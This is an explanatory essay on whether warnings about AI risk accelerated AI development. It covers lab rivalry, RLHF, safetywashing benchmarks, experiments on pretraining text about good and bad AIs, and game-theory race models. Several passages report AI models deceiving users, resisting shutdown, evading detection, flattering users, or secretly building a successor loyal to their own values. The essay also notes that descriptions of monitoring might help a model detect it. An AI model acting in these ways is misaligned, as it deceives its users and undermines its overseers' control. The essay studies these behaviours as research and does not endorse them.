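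A company can speed up its rivals even when it holds back its own product. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, to avoid hastening the release of such chatbots. Mallaby writes that OpenAI then heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch, and rushed out ChatGPT. Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." This is one historian's account, and OpenAI would surely have released a chatbot at some point without the rumour.

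Once a company is in the race, its safety motives become hard to tell apart from its commercial ones. In October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a small model that people could run on their own computers. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", according to trial exhibits quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. This reasoning is consistent with wanting either fewer reckless developers or fewer competitors.

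By June 2026 Hassabis was describing "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, and he said at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that he feared a race to the bottom among the top laboratories.

### The race to the top

Anthropic replies that a new competitor can also make the others behave better, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". If a company can be careful and still succeed, customers, employees and governments will press its rivals to match its standards, and governments can then turn the shared standards into law.

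The best evidence for this is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, in which the company pledged not to develop or release models above certain levels of dangerous capability until it had strong enough safeguards. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's policy came first and gave the others a working example, but it was not the only influence. Outside researchers had promoted the idea, and the British government had asked companies for safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who was then a trustee of Anthropic, argued that such policies made effective regulation more likely, though he did not think voluntary promises could replace it.

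Anthropic also raced its rivals on capabilities and features. In a presentation that journalists obtained in April 2023, it told investors it planned to spend a billion dollars over eighteen months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. That July it let Claude read about 75,000 words at a time, several times more than ChatGPT could. In October 2024 it was the first big company to release an AI agent that operated a computer by itself. Rivals can copy a popular feature as easily as a safety policy, and they are usually more certain to profit from the feature.

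In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful competitor take the lead. But the old pledge mattered most when safeguards were late and a rival was close behind, which is the situation the new version exempts. A race to the top works only if Anthropic's conduct shapes its rivals' conduct, yet the new rule makes Anthropic's own conduct depend partly on how close those rivals are.

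The record so far suggests that a careful company can spread worthwhile practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a framework and testing for dangerous abilities. It is much less clear that such a company can spread a willingness to stop, and Amodei's original argument also depended on some of that.

### What would have happened anyway

Most of the advances behind modern AI owed little to warnings about extinction. Google started Google Brain in 2011 to apply large neural networks to problems such as speech and image recognition. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, where programs identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up, and much of the field concluded from this result that such networks worked if trained on enough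 data with fast chips. In 2017 eight Google researchers working on machine translation invented the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs. Computing power also kept getting cheaper, at first largely because people wanted better graphics for video games.

Someone would very likely have used these advances to build large language models eventually. The serious argument for acceleration, which Hao makes well, is about who was willing to pay for enormous ones, and when. Google had the transformer, and after GPT-3 its head of AI research, Jeff Dean, proposed pooling resources to train one giant model, but its leaders did not take up the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. Facebook's leaders turned down a similar request. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such an expensive technology without explaining exactly what it would be good for.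 In Hao's view, funding such models took OpenAI's billionaire backers, its unusual beliefs about AGI and Altman's talent for fundraising.

Hao may exaggerate how alone OpenAI was. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Nvidia trained a language model with 8.3 billion in 2019, and Microsoft trained one with 17 billion in early 2020, several months before GPT-3 appeared with 175 billion. Both companies were partly following GPT-2, so their models don't fully show what would have happened without OpenAI. But neither company needed to fear an AI catastrophe to build a model several times the size of GPT-2. Alec Radford, who did the original work on GPT at OpenAI, was not known as a safety advocate either.

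Published estimates of the acceleration are informal. One critic of Anthropic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but gives no calculation. Even if that is right, the warnings caused only part of the speed-up, because Altman, Musk and Sutskever might have started an AI company for other reasons.

An invented example shows why the number of years matters. Suppose dangerous AI arrives in 2034 and brings a 20% chance of catastrophe. Suppose each extra year of preparation would have lowered that chance by one percentage point, and having worried people in charge of some laboratories has lowered it by two.

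| If the worried founders had never acted, dangerous AI would have come | Risk without them | Their effect |
|---|---|---|
| one year later | 21% | lowered the risk by 1 point |
| three years later | 19% | raised the risk by 1 point |
| never | 0% | raised the risk by 20 points |

With a one-year delay, the world without them gains one point of safety from the extra time but loses two from the missing caution. With a three-year delay, the gain from extra time is larger than the loss. Torres's suggestion that there might be no race at all without the doomers belongs in the bottom row, where the founders are fully to blame for the race. The evidence about Google Brain, ImageNet and the transformer counts heavily against that row. It does little to decide between the other two rows, and a modest change in the invented numbers would reverse the result in either.

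A delay at the start may also shrink over time. If the first huge language model had come three years later, its builders would have had cheaper and better chips and could have scaled up faster, perhaps with less warning for everyone else. People at OpenAI called this a hardware overhang and used it as a reason to move early. Christiano thought in hindsight that the effect was real, and guessed that it outweighed all the extra direct work safety researchers would have done if AI had progressed more slowly.

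Opponents answer that OpenAI's demand for chips led Microsoft to build more data centres and Nvidia to make more chips, so the overhang would have been smaller without that demand. They are probably right about recent years. Their claim is less obvious for the years before ChatGPT, when AI companies bought a smaller share of the chips.

The warnings seem more likely to have caused part of a one-to-three-year speed-up in large language models than to have had no effect or to have started a race that would otherwise never have begun. This is a judgment, and someone who finds Hao's account of Google and China more convincing could reasonably put the figure higher.

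### Danger as advertising

When a company calls its own product dangerous, it also implies that the product is powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing the risk that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. Some researchers at the time accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and GPT-2 looks harmless today.

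In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on five kinds of catastrophic danger from AI. Seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls the essay a pitch deck as well as a warning, because investors like to hear that a technology is the most consequential in history and that the company selling it is the responsible one. It also calls Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxes, too modest for someone who thinks civilization may be a year or two from serious trouble.

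The timing is weak evidence. Investors do not normally negotiate a $30 billion deal in seventeen days, so most of the work must have come before the essay. Anthropic also publishes warnings and raises money so often that the two will sometimes fall close together. Plenty of money has gone to people who don't warn about AI. Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical" in 2016, and his company spent heavily to catch up with OpenAI after ChatGPT came out.

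OpenAI's history suggests that its products attracted investors more than its warnings did. By 2019 it had warned the public about GPT-2, yet Bill Gates still opposed Microsoft's investment in the company. According to Hao, he wanted a model that could read books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions about them. That April, a few researchers flew to Seattle and showed him an improved GPT-2 that could do a little of this, which persuaded him just enough for Microsoft's billion-dollar investment to go ahead. Much more money came after ChatGPT, when millions of people could try the product themselves. OpenAI's annualized revenue then rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer, which gave investors an ordinary commercial reason to invest.

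Revenue alone cannot justify the highest valuations, which depend on AI becoming far more useful than it is now. Talk of AI's enormous power probably helps to support those valuations, but optimists who promise that AI will cure every disease make the same claim about its power without frightening customers.

Claude Mythos Preview is a harder case for the sceptics than GPT-2 was. In 2026 Anthropic restricted the model to selected organizations because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The announcement drew a great deal of attention, but the restriction kept the model from most of the people who would have paid for it. This time, outsiders could also confirm that the model was unusually capable. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that an early version could succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. The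 publicity value of an accurate warning is not a reason for a company to withhold it, but it is a reason to have someone outside the company check it.

Worry about AI seems to have helped these companies most when they were small, by attracting people. Before OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year, then added $100,000 the day after the launch because it expected DeepMind to try to hire them away. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. As DeepMind prepared its counteroffers, Altman told Musk that the team felt great and was saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Anthropic later attracted people with the same motive who thought OpenAI had let them down. By 2026, companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay whatever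 they liked, but in 2015 and 2021 many of the people they needed probably would not have come for money alone.

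## Safety research and published warnings that changed the systems themselves

Many people worried about AI risk joined OpenAI, and later Anthropic, to work on safety. Their best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also made language models much easier to use, and critics within the safety community complain that it helped to sell them. Some researchers suspect that the warnings themselves also affect how models behave. LLMs learn from published text, including decades of stories and essays in which AI turns on its makers, and may pick up from it how an AI is supposed to behave.

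### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A newly trained LLM continues whatever text it receives, which may not be what the user wants. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to do this in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a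 reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher. This step used the reward model because the contractors could not read as many answers as the training required. The team can then collect rankings of the improved model's answers and repeat the last two steps.

The method appealed to people working on alignment because nobody knows how to write down human values as a formula, but people can often recognize a good answer. However, the model learns to give answers that raters like, which are not always right. The finished model, InstructGPT, sometimes hedged absurdly, probably in part because OpenAI had told its contractors to reward humility. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. A more capable system might find answers that look excellent to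 its raters but are harmful in ways the raters can't see.

As a product, InstructGPT was a large improvement. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment would be more cost-effective than training a larger model.

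"Alignment" in that sentence mostly means doing what the user asks. InstructGPT did improve in some ways that matter for safety. For example, it made things up about half as often as GPT-3 when it worked only from text the user supplied. But it followed most harmful instructions, and when the researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The training made the model more obedient to users with good or bad intentions, and much more attractive to customers.

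OpenAI then used RLHF in ChatGPT, which it launched in November 2022. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months later, according to a Reuters report quoted in a reader's comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

### A few days or a few months

Paul Christiano began working on RLHF at OpenAI in 2017 and left at the start of 2021. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use feedback from real people immediately instead of simulating it first. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), two months after ChatGPT came out.

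He saw RLHF as a first step. He already expected simple versions to fail eventually, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI's actions, and because an AI might behave well until it could no longer be stopped. He wanted to work on remedies such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. These remedies also depend on learning from expensive human judgments, which most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought impractical. It is also hard to interest people in an exotic failure of RLHF when nobody has built it and existing models still have plenty of ordinary faults.

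As for the harm, Christiano thought RLHF mattered little to profits at the time. He argued that companies could get nearly the same result by training a model to imitate good answers, and would certainly have adopted RLHF once it became profitable. He thought avoiding such work to slow AI down was like opposing improvements to the tax code so that the public would hate taxes more. He also argued that keeping models awkward would hide how capable they had become, so progress would look slow for a while and then arrive more abruptly. In a footnote added much later, he made a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

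One reader, whom Christiano calls Oliver, found this very hard to believe. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. He added that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which hardly counted because it employed many of the same people.

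Christiano replied that the model behind ChatGPT was considerably better than GPT-3 in other ways. ChatGPT was also free and easy to talk to, and most people had not noticed how far language models had come. He expected that a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same reception.

The two sides got closer once they converted the extra investment into how much sooner powerful AI would arrive. Oliver put total investment in AI, counted very broadly, at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano accepted that this was possible. He guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Oliver guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because this money would go more directly toward AGI than most AI investment and because there was some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much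 worse. He also worried that ChatGPT had brought in Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the existing AGI laboratories.

Neither had much data. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, widely known as Sydney, that behaved erratically, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Oliver took it as a sign that companies needed RLHF to make a product they could sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. One chatbot, whose training method outsiders had to guess, is not enough evidence to show whether RLHF made that difference.

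Christiano's claim that RLHF would have come anyway also supports his case less than it seems to. Another reader pointed out that if other people would have done the same work, its safety benefits would have come anyway too. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, but that applies to the harm as well. His better argument is that the safety team worked on RLHF before it was worth much money, so researchers could begin learning from it immediately, while the commercial gains had to wait for models good enough to sell. On this view, the early start gave researchers years of lessons but caused perhaps only a few weeks of acceleration.

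The value of those years is less clear. Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on models of GPT-3's generation and seemed to succeed only later. Debate and similar methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected before they became interesting. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on methods suited to smaller models in the meantime. He finds this the most convincing argument that the work didn't have much impact.

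Even Oliver's sixteen weeks is short compared with the one to three years by which OpenAI may have sped up the arrival of large language models. Christiano thinks the stronger argument for harm is that people worried about safety helped train language models at all, whether or not they used RLHF. That seems right. RLHF probably made AI more profitable somewhat sooner, but a company unconcerned about extinction would still have had good reason to make its chatbot follow instructions.

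### Safety scores that rise with capability

RLHF is only one method, and arguably more useful to business than most. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined more broadly whether the field's standard tests of AI safety measure anything different from general ability. If they don't, a company can train a larger model, get higher safety scores and announce progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. Several of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, so the criticism came from people who wanted safety research to succeed.

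Ren and colleagues began with the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others. The researchers used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as a capability score for each model. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, always counting a higher score as safer, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to look less safe.

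| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
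| Human jailbreaks | resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | not just repeating the answer the user favours | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 68% with one another. By that standard, the first four safety benchmarks in the table are really capability tests. Of these, MT-Bench is closest to what RLHF trains for. Ren and colleagues estimated that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem.

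Verbal arguments were a poor guide to which safety benchmarks improved with general capability. Larger models do better on the ETHICS benchmark because it mostly tests whether a model knows what people consider wrong, and larger models know more. This holds even though it sounds plausible that a machine's grasp of ethics is separate from its intelligence. But on the sycophancy test, which measures what models tend to do, more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

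These correlations show that a high score on such a benchmark is poor evidence that anyone did extra work on safety. They do not show that safety research makes AI more capable, because they compare models from different developers, and the larger models could rank higher on both measures even if nobody had done any safety research. A team could also make one model more truthful without making it better at anything else.

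A warning could still do harm through these benchmarks. If it persuades donors to pay for safety research, researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work. Ren and colleagues name grant applications as one cause of this safetywashing, along with public relations and treating anything a famous safety researcher does as safety research. They don't estimate how much money was misdirected this way. If it was a lot, some of the funding that the warnings raised went to speeding AI up, and officials who relied on the benchmark scores may have felt safer than they were.

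More optimistically, a high correlation could also mean that the problem will largely fix itself as models improve. Ren and colleagues accept this where a benchmark really measures something we want, and they advise safety researchers to move on to problems that scale won't solve. But general progress also gives models more of the knowledge needed to make weapons, so danger can rise even as the average score on safety benchmarks improves. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and they recommend measuring the correlations again as training methods change.

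### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) that a model that learns to predict essays about powerful AI with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals itself. He called this suspected effect "self-fulfilling misalignment."

During pretraining, the long first stage of training, an LLM learns to predict enormous quantities of text, and so learns what kinds of character appear in it and how each tends to behave. When a developer then tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it can draw on what it has learned about AI assistants to continue convincingly. If most of the powerful AIs in its training text lie to their makers and resist being switched off, it has learned to play the role that way. This explanation doesn't assume that the model had any goals beforehand, or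 that an essay's author approved of the behaviour, since a warning that AIs will deceive people and a story in which one does so both associate AI with deception.

Real models have deceived users, avoided shutdown and tried to escape detection, and Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* notes how closely some of this resembles fiction. The resemblance is weak evidence that models learned the behaviour from fiction, because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. A model that has learned to complete tasks could resist shutdown without having read about it. People who warn about AI predicted the behaviour for the same reason. Turner himself told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical".

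In a discussion of Turner's essay, one reader proposed training a small model further on Yudkowsky's writing or on stories about misaligned AI to see whether it got worse. Someone replied that similar evidence already existed, and that a better test would scatter such text through the original pretraining data, as happens in practice. Further training on a single subject can change a model's behaviour a good deal, but it doesn't show what effect the same documents have when they are a tiny fraction of the training data.

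### Training models on good and bad AIs

For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and varied only the text about AI between models.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used lists of forbidden terms to remove nearly everything about AI, including stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000. This removed about 9% of the documents. They trained two more models on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, written by other LLMs, that made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AIs behaving well. These documents took the form of news reports, research papers, film plots and passages of science fiction.

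The researchers then tested the models on 4,174 hypothetical situations. In one, the model has to design its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals, or secretly loyal to the model's own values while deceiving the people who check it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published material on AI safety, basing this one on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control. The synthetic documents covered situations from about two-thirds of the questions. The remaining third, drawn from textbooks, tested whether any effect extended to situations the documents did not specifically cover.

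Finally, the models went through post-training, which turns a raw LLM into an assistant. This included about two million example conversations and a method related to RLHF that trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The figures after post-training are for the first group of questions, when the models were not told what sort of assistant to be.

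| Text about AI in pretraining | Raw model | Raw model, textbook questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| nearly all of it removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| bad AIs added only at the very end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| good AIs added only at the very end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

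These results partly support Turner's hypothesis. Training text about AI clearly affects how a model answers such questions, and some of the effect remains after post-training. But examples of good AIs had a much larger and more consistent effect than examples of bad ones. When Tice and colleagues added the bad examples throughout training, the raw model got only slightly worse on the first group of questions and no worse on the textbook ones. Since each question has two possible answers, 51% is about what a model would score by guessing.

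After post-training, the model trained throughout on text about bad AIs behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning early what bad behaviour looks like may make a model easier to train out of it, though they do not claim to understand the result fully. The bad examples did lasting damage only when they came late, in the last short stretch of training. Half of the text in that stretch was synthetic documents, and essays about AI risk normally reach a model very differently.

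The comparison between ordinary and filtered data is a better guide to the effect of real text. After post-training, the gap was four percentage points with no further instruction and ten when the researchers told the models that they were AI assistants. The team trained each version only once, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

We also cannot say how much of that gap comes from warnings, because the filter removed safety essays along with science fiction, news reports and other discussion of AI. Separating their effects would require training more models, for instance one with only the warnings removed from its data and another with only the fiction removed.

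Tice and colleagues tried adding cheerful fiction about AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but it helped far less than their synthetic documents. They suggest this is because most of a story's words go to plot and scenery. If the same is true of stories about unpleasant AIs, an essay that lists the ways an AI might deceive its makers could affect a model more, per word, than *The Terminator* does. This is speculative, because the stories also resembled the test questions much less than the synthetic documents did.

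These multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence about the risk of a disaster. The models were too weak to carry out a complicated deception, and a model that chooses the dishonest option in an imaginary dilemma may not lie to a user. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones and had much simpler post-training. OLMo 3, an open model of about the same size that was not trained on these synthetic documents, chose the misaligned action 15% of the time on the same questions with no further instruction. More thorough ordinary training may therefore achieve much of what the good examples achieved.

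### Filtering, adding good examples and writing less

If the effect is real, developers could filter out text about misaligned AI. In these experiments, filtering helped, but less than adding good examples to unfiltered data. Before post-training, doing both improved the models further when the good examples ran throughout training, but not when they came only at the very end. After post-training, combining the two made no consistent difference. Tice and colleagues point out that many of their good examples show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, and that a model trained without any text about such choices may not recognize one when it comes up. They still see a use for filtering particular material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which might help a model detect monitoring.

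Adding good examples also takes little extra work, because a developer can do it near the end of pretraining, without starting again or searching the entire web for bad influences. It lowered the models' average score on seven capability tests by two to four percentage points, so this is not a case of safety research making AI more capable. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes it behave badly in general, and the good examples did not prevent this. A developer could also use the same technique to instil values that most people would reject.

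The remaining option is for people to write less about dangerous AI. One commenter on Turner's essay doubted that self-censorship would make any difference among trillions of tokens of training data. Even if a few hundred worried writers stopped publishing, the novels, films and news stories would remain. Another commenter wanted websites that discuss misalignment to block the programs that collect training data. That would keep the essays available to human readers, although no method of blocking is foolproof.

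Silence would also have a drawback that filtering doesn't. Tice and colleagues built their good examples from questions about dangers that safety writers had described, so the most effective remedy in their experiments depended on published warnings. Developers can remove a worrying essay from the training data, but they can't train a model to handle a danger that no one has thought of. In the same discussion, one reader thanked the author and predicted that people would use the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against doomers, as if the doomers' speculation were the real problem. On the present evidence that would be unfair, since developers choose their models' training data and already have better remedies than asking everyone else to keep quiet.

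## What race models say about when a warning raises risk

Several founders told themselves that a careful newcomer would make the race safer. Whether that is true depends on how competitors react to one another, which economists and political scientists study with game theory. A race model specifies what each competitor wants and can do. Researchers then solve it for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own. The models below can show which beliefs make it worthwhile to cut corners on safety, which matters here because a warning works by changing beliefs. Their numbers are illustrative, so they cannot predict what real companies or states will do.

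### Capability, safety and enmity

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

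A team values its own successful AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. The team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's safe AI would be as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) that enmity does not require hatred. A state may loathe its rival but lose little if the rival gets a better fighter jet first, while it has much more to lose if the technology decides which of them dominates the other.

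In this model, more enmity never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a limit of 1. If µ is 1 and e is 0.8, the chance of disaster is then about 38% with two teams and 58% with three.

Since e and n appear only as a product, adding a third team to a two-team race leaves the risk unchanged only if its arrival reduces enmity by a third. That is a demanding standard for a founder who joins the race to make it friendlier. Such founders would also argue that they are more careful than their rivals, but the calculation leaves this out because the model assumes that every team dislikes disaster equally.

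### What a lead allows

Now suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. The laggard can still win by taking fewer precautions. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard must choose a safety level just below s − D, so winning this way is worth about s − D to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and the laggard then gets 1 − e. Undercutting therefore pays whenever

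s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1. This is the most careful the leader can be without tempting the laggard to overtake, and it matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%, although nobody's technology or skill has changed. If the lead instead shrinks to 0.1 while enmity stays at 0.5, the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

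### One warning with two messages

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team already knows how dangerous the technology is, so the teams have no mistaken belief for a warning to correct. The following extension is not in their paper and uses invented numbers. Suppose the true probability of disaster is still 1 − s, but the teams believe it is k(1 − s), where k is between 0 and 1. A lower k means more complacent teams.

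The laggard now compares what it believes it would get by undercutting, 1 − k(1 − s + D), with what it believes it would get by losing, (1 − e)(1 − k(1 − s)). Setting these equal gives the leader's safety:

s = D/e − (1 − k)/k.

Safety never falls below D, because even a laggard that takes no precautions cannot overtake a leader whose safety is D.

People who warn about AI want to correct k. But listeners may conclude from the same warning that AI will determine who holds power, which raises e. The lead is 0.3 throughout the table.

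| What the teams believe | k | e | Leader's safety | True chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the warning | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 65% |
| AI is as dangerous as it really is | 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| the same, and losing is as bad as disaster | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 70% |

The warning does more harm than good if it raises enmity above about 0.86. If enmity rises only to 0.7, teams that take in both messages have a 57% chance of disaster, which is still lower than before the warning. But if they hear only about the power, so that k stays at 0.8, the chance is 70%. Mock thinks Hegseth heard only the part about power.

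The break-even point also depends on how complacent the teams were before the warning. If k starts at 0.9, the warning raises risk once enmity passes about 0.61. If the teams already understood the danger perfectly, any increase in enmity raises risk. Teams with a k below about 0.77 already take as much risk as the race can induce, so a warning that corrects their belief cannot increase it. This suggests that a speech about AI deciding the fate of nations is most dangerous when the audience already accepts the safety argument.

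The effect of a warning also depends on which team learns the truth. The leader's precautions depend on how tempted the laggard is, so the chance of disaster stays at 65% if only the leader learns the truth but falls to 40% if only the laggard does. Much of the worry about AI has been inside the leading companies, where it would be less useful. This conclusion assumes that both teams know exactly where they stand. If they don't, the leader's own beliefs also affect its precautions.

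It is hard to warn that AI is dangerous without also suggesting that it is powerful, because an AI that could kill everyone sounds like one that could win a war. People who give the warning can still say that nobody knows how to control such an AI, which makes winning the race look less attractive and more dangerous.

The physicists who built the atomic bomb had to weigh both the danger of the technology and the progress of a rival. In 1942 Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Further calculations made this look very unlikely, but according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Teller and his fellow physicists kept worrying until after the first test. The paper attributes the decision to go ahead partly to uncertainty about how far Germany had got. That explanation fits 1942 better than July 1945, when the test took place, because Germany was already out of the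 war.

### What rivals know about each other

The most surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* is that knowledge can increase the risk of disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster in three races, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
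| five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| two teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting a corner would win the race or only make its own AI more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* described this as close to the real situation in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. It describes today's companies poorly, because they compare their models on the same tests every month.

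The more practical comparison is between the last two columns. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones gamble, and a reckless team wins only if all the others are weak too. If everyone's capability is public, the leader gambles when another team is close behind. Making capability public increases the danger in the first row but reduces it in the last, so the claim in the paper's summary that more information increases the danger is too strong.

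Emery-Xu and colleagues generalized the model by adding luck. The team with the higher score no longer always wins, and a parameter they call decisiveness sets how much a lead improves a team's odds. A team ahead by 0.3 wins about 65% of the time at a decisiveness of 2 and about 95% at 10. The more decisive the race, the more a team can gain by skipping a precaution. In their main simulation, which sets enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is above 6. Below that, openness mainly lets teams far behind see that recklessness won't help them.

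Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to catch up. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the American total had passed 1,000. The Air Force's estimate was itself a warning, and it helped cause the kind of build-up it warned of. The researchers chose their cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases do not test it, but this one shows how much harm an exaggerated account of a rival's progress can do.

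A warning can also raise risk by making the race seem more decisive. In the race for the atomic bomb, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the range had narrowed, the Americans could forecast when they would have a bomb, and spending soared. Someone who announces that AGI is three years away and that the remaining steps are known tells listeners that the race has become decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues caution that believing hype about rapid, certain progress may raise the risk needlessly. Their caution applies only if the hype is wrong, because if AGI really is three years away, the people building it will probably notice without being told.

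### Safer technology and bolder racers

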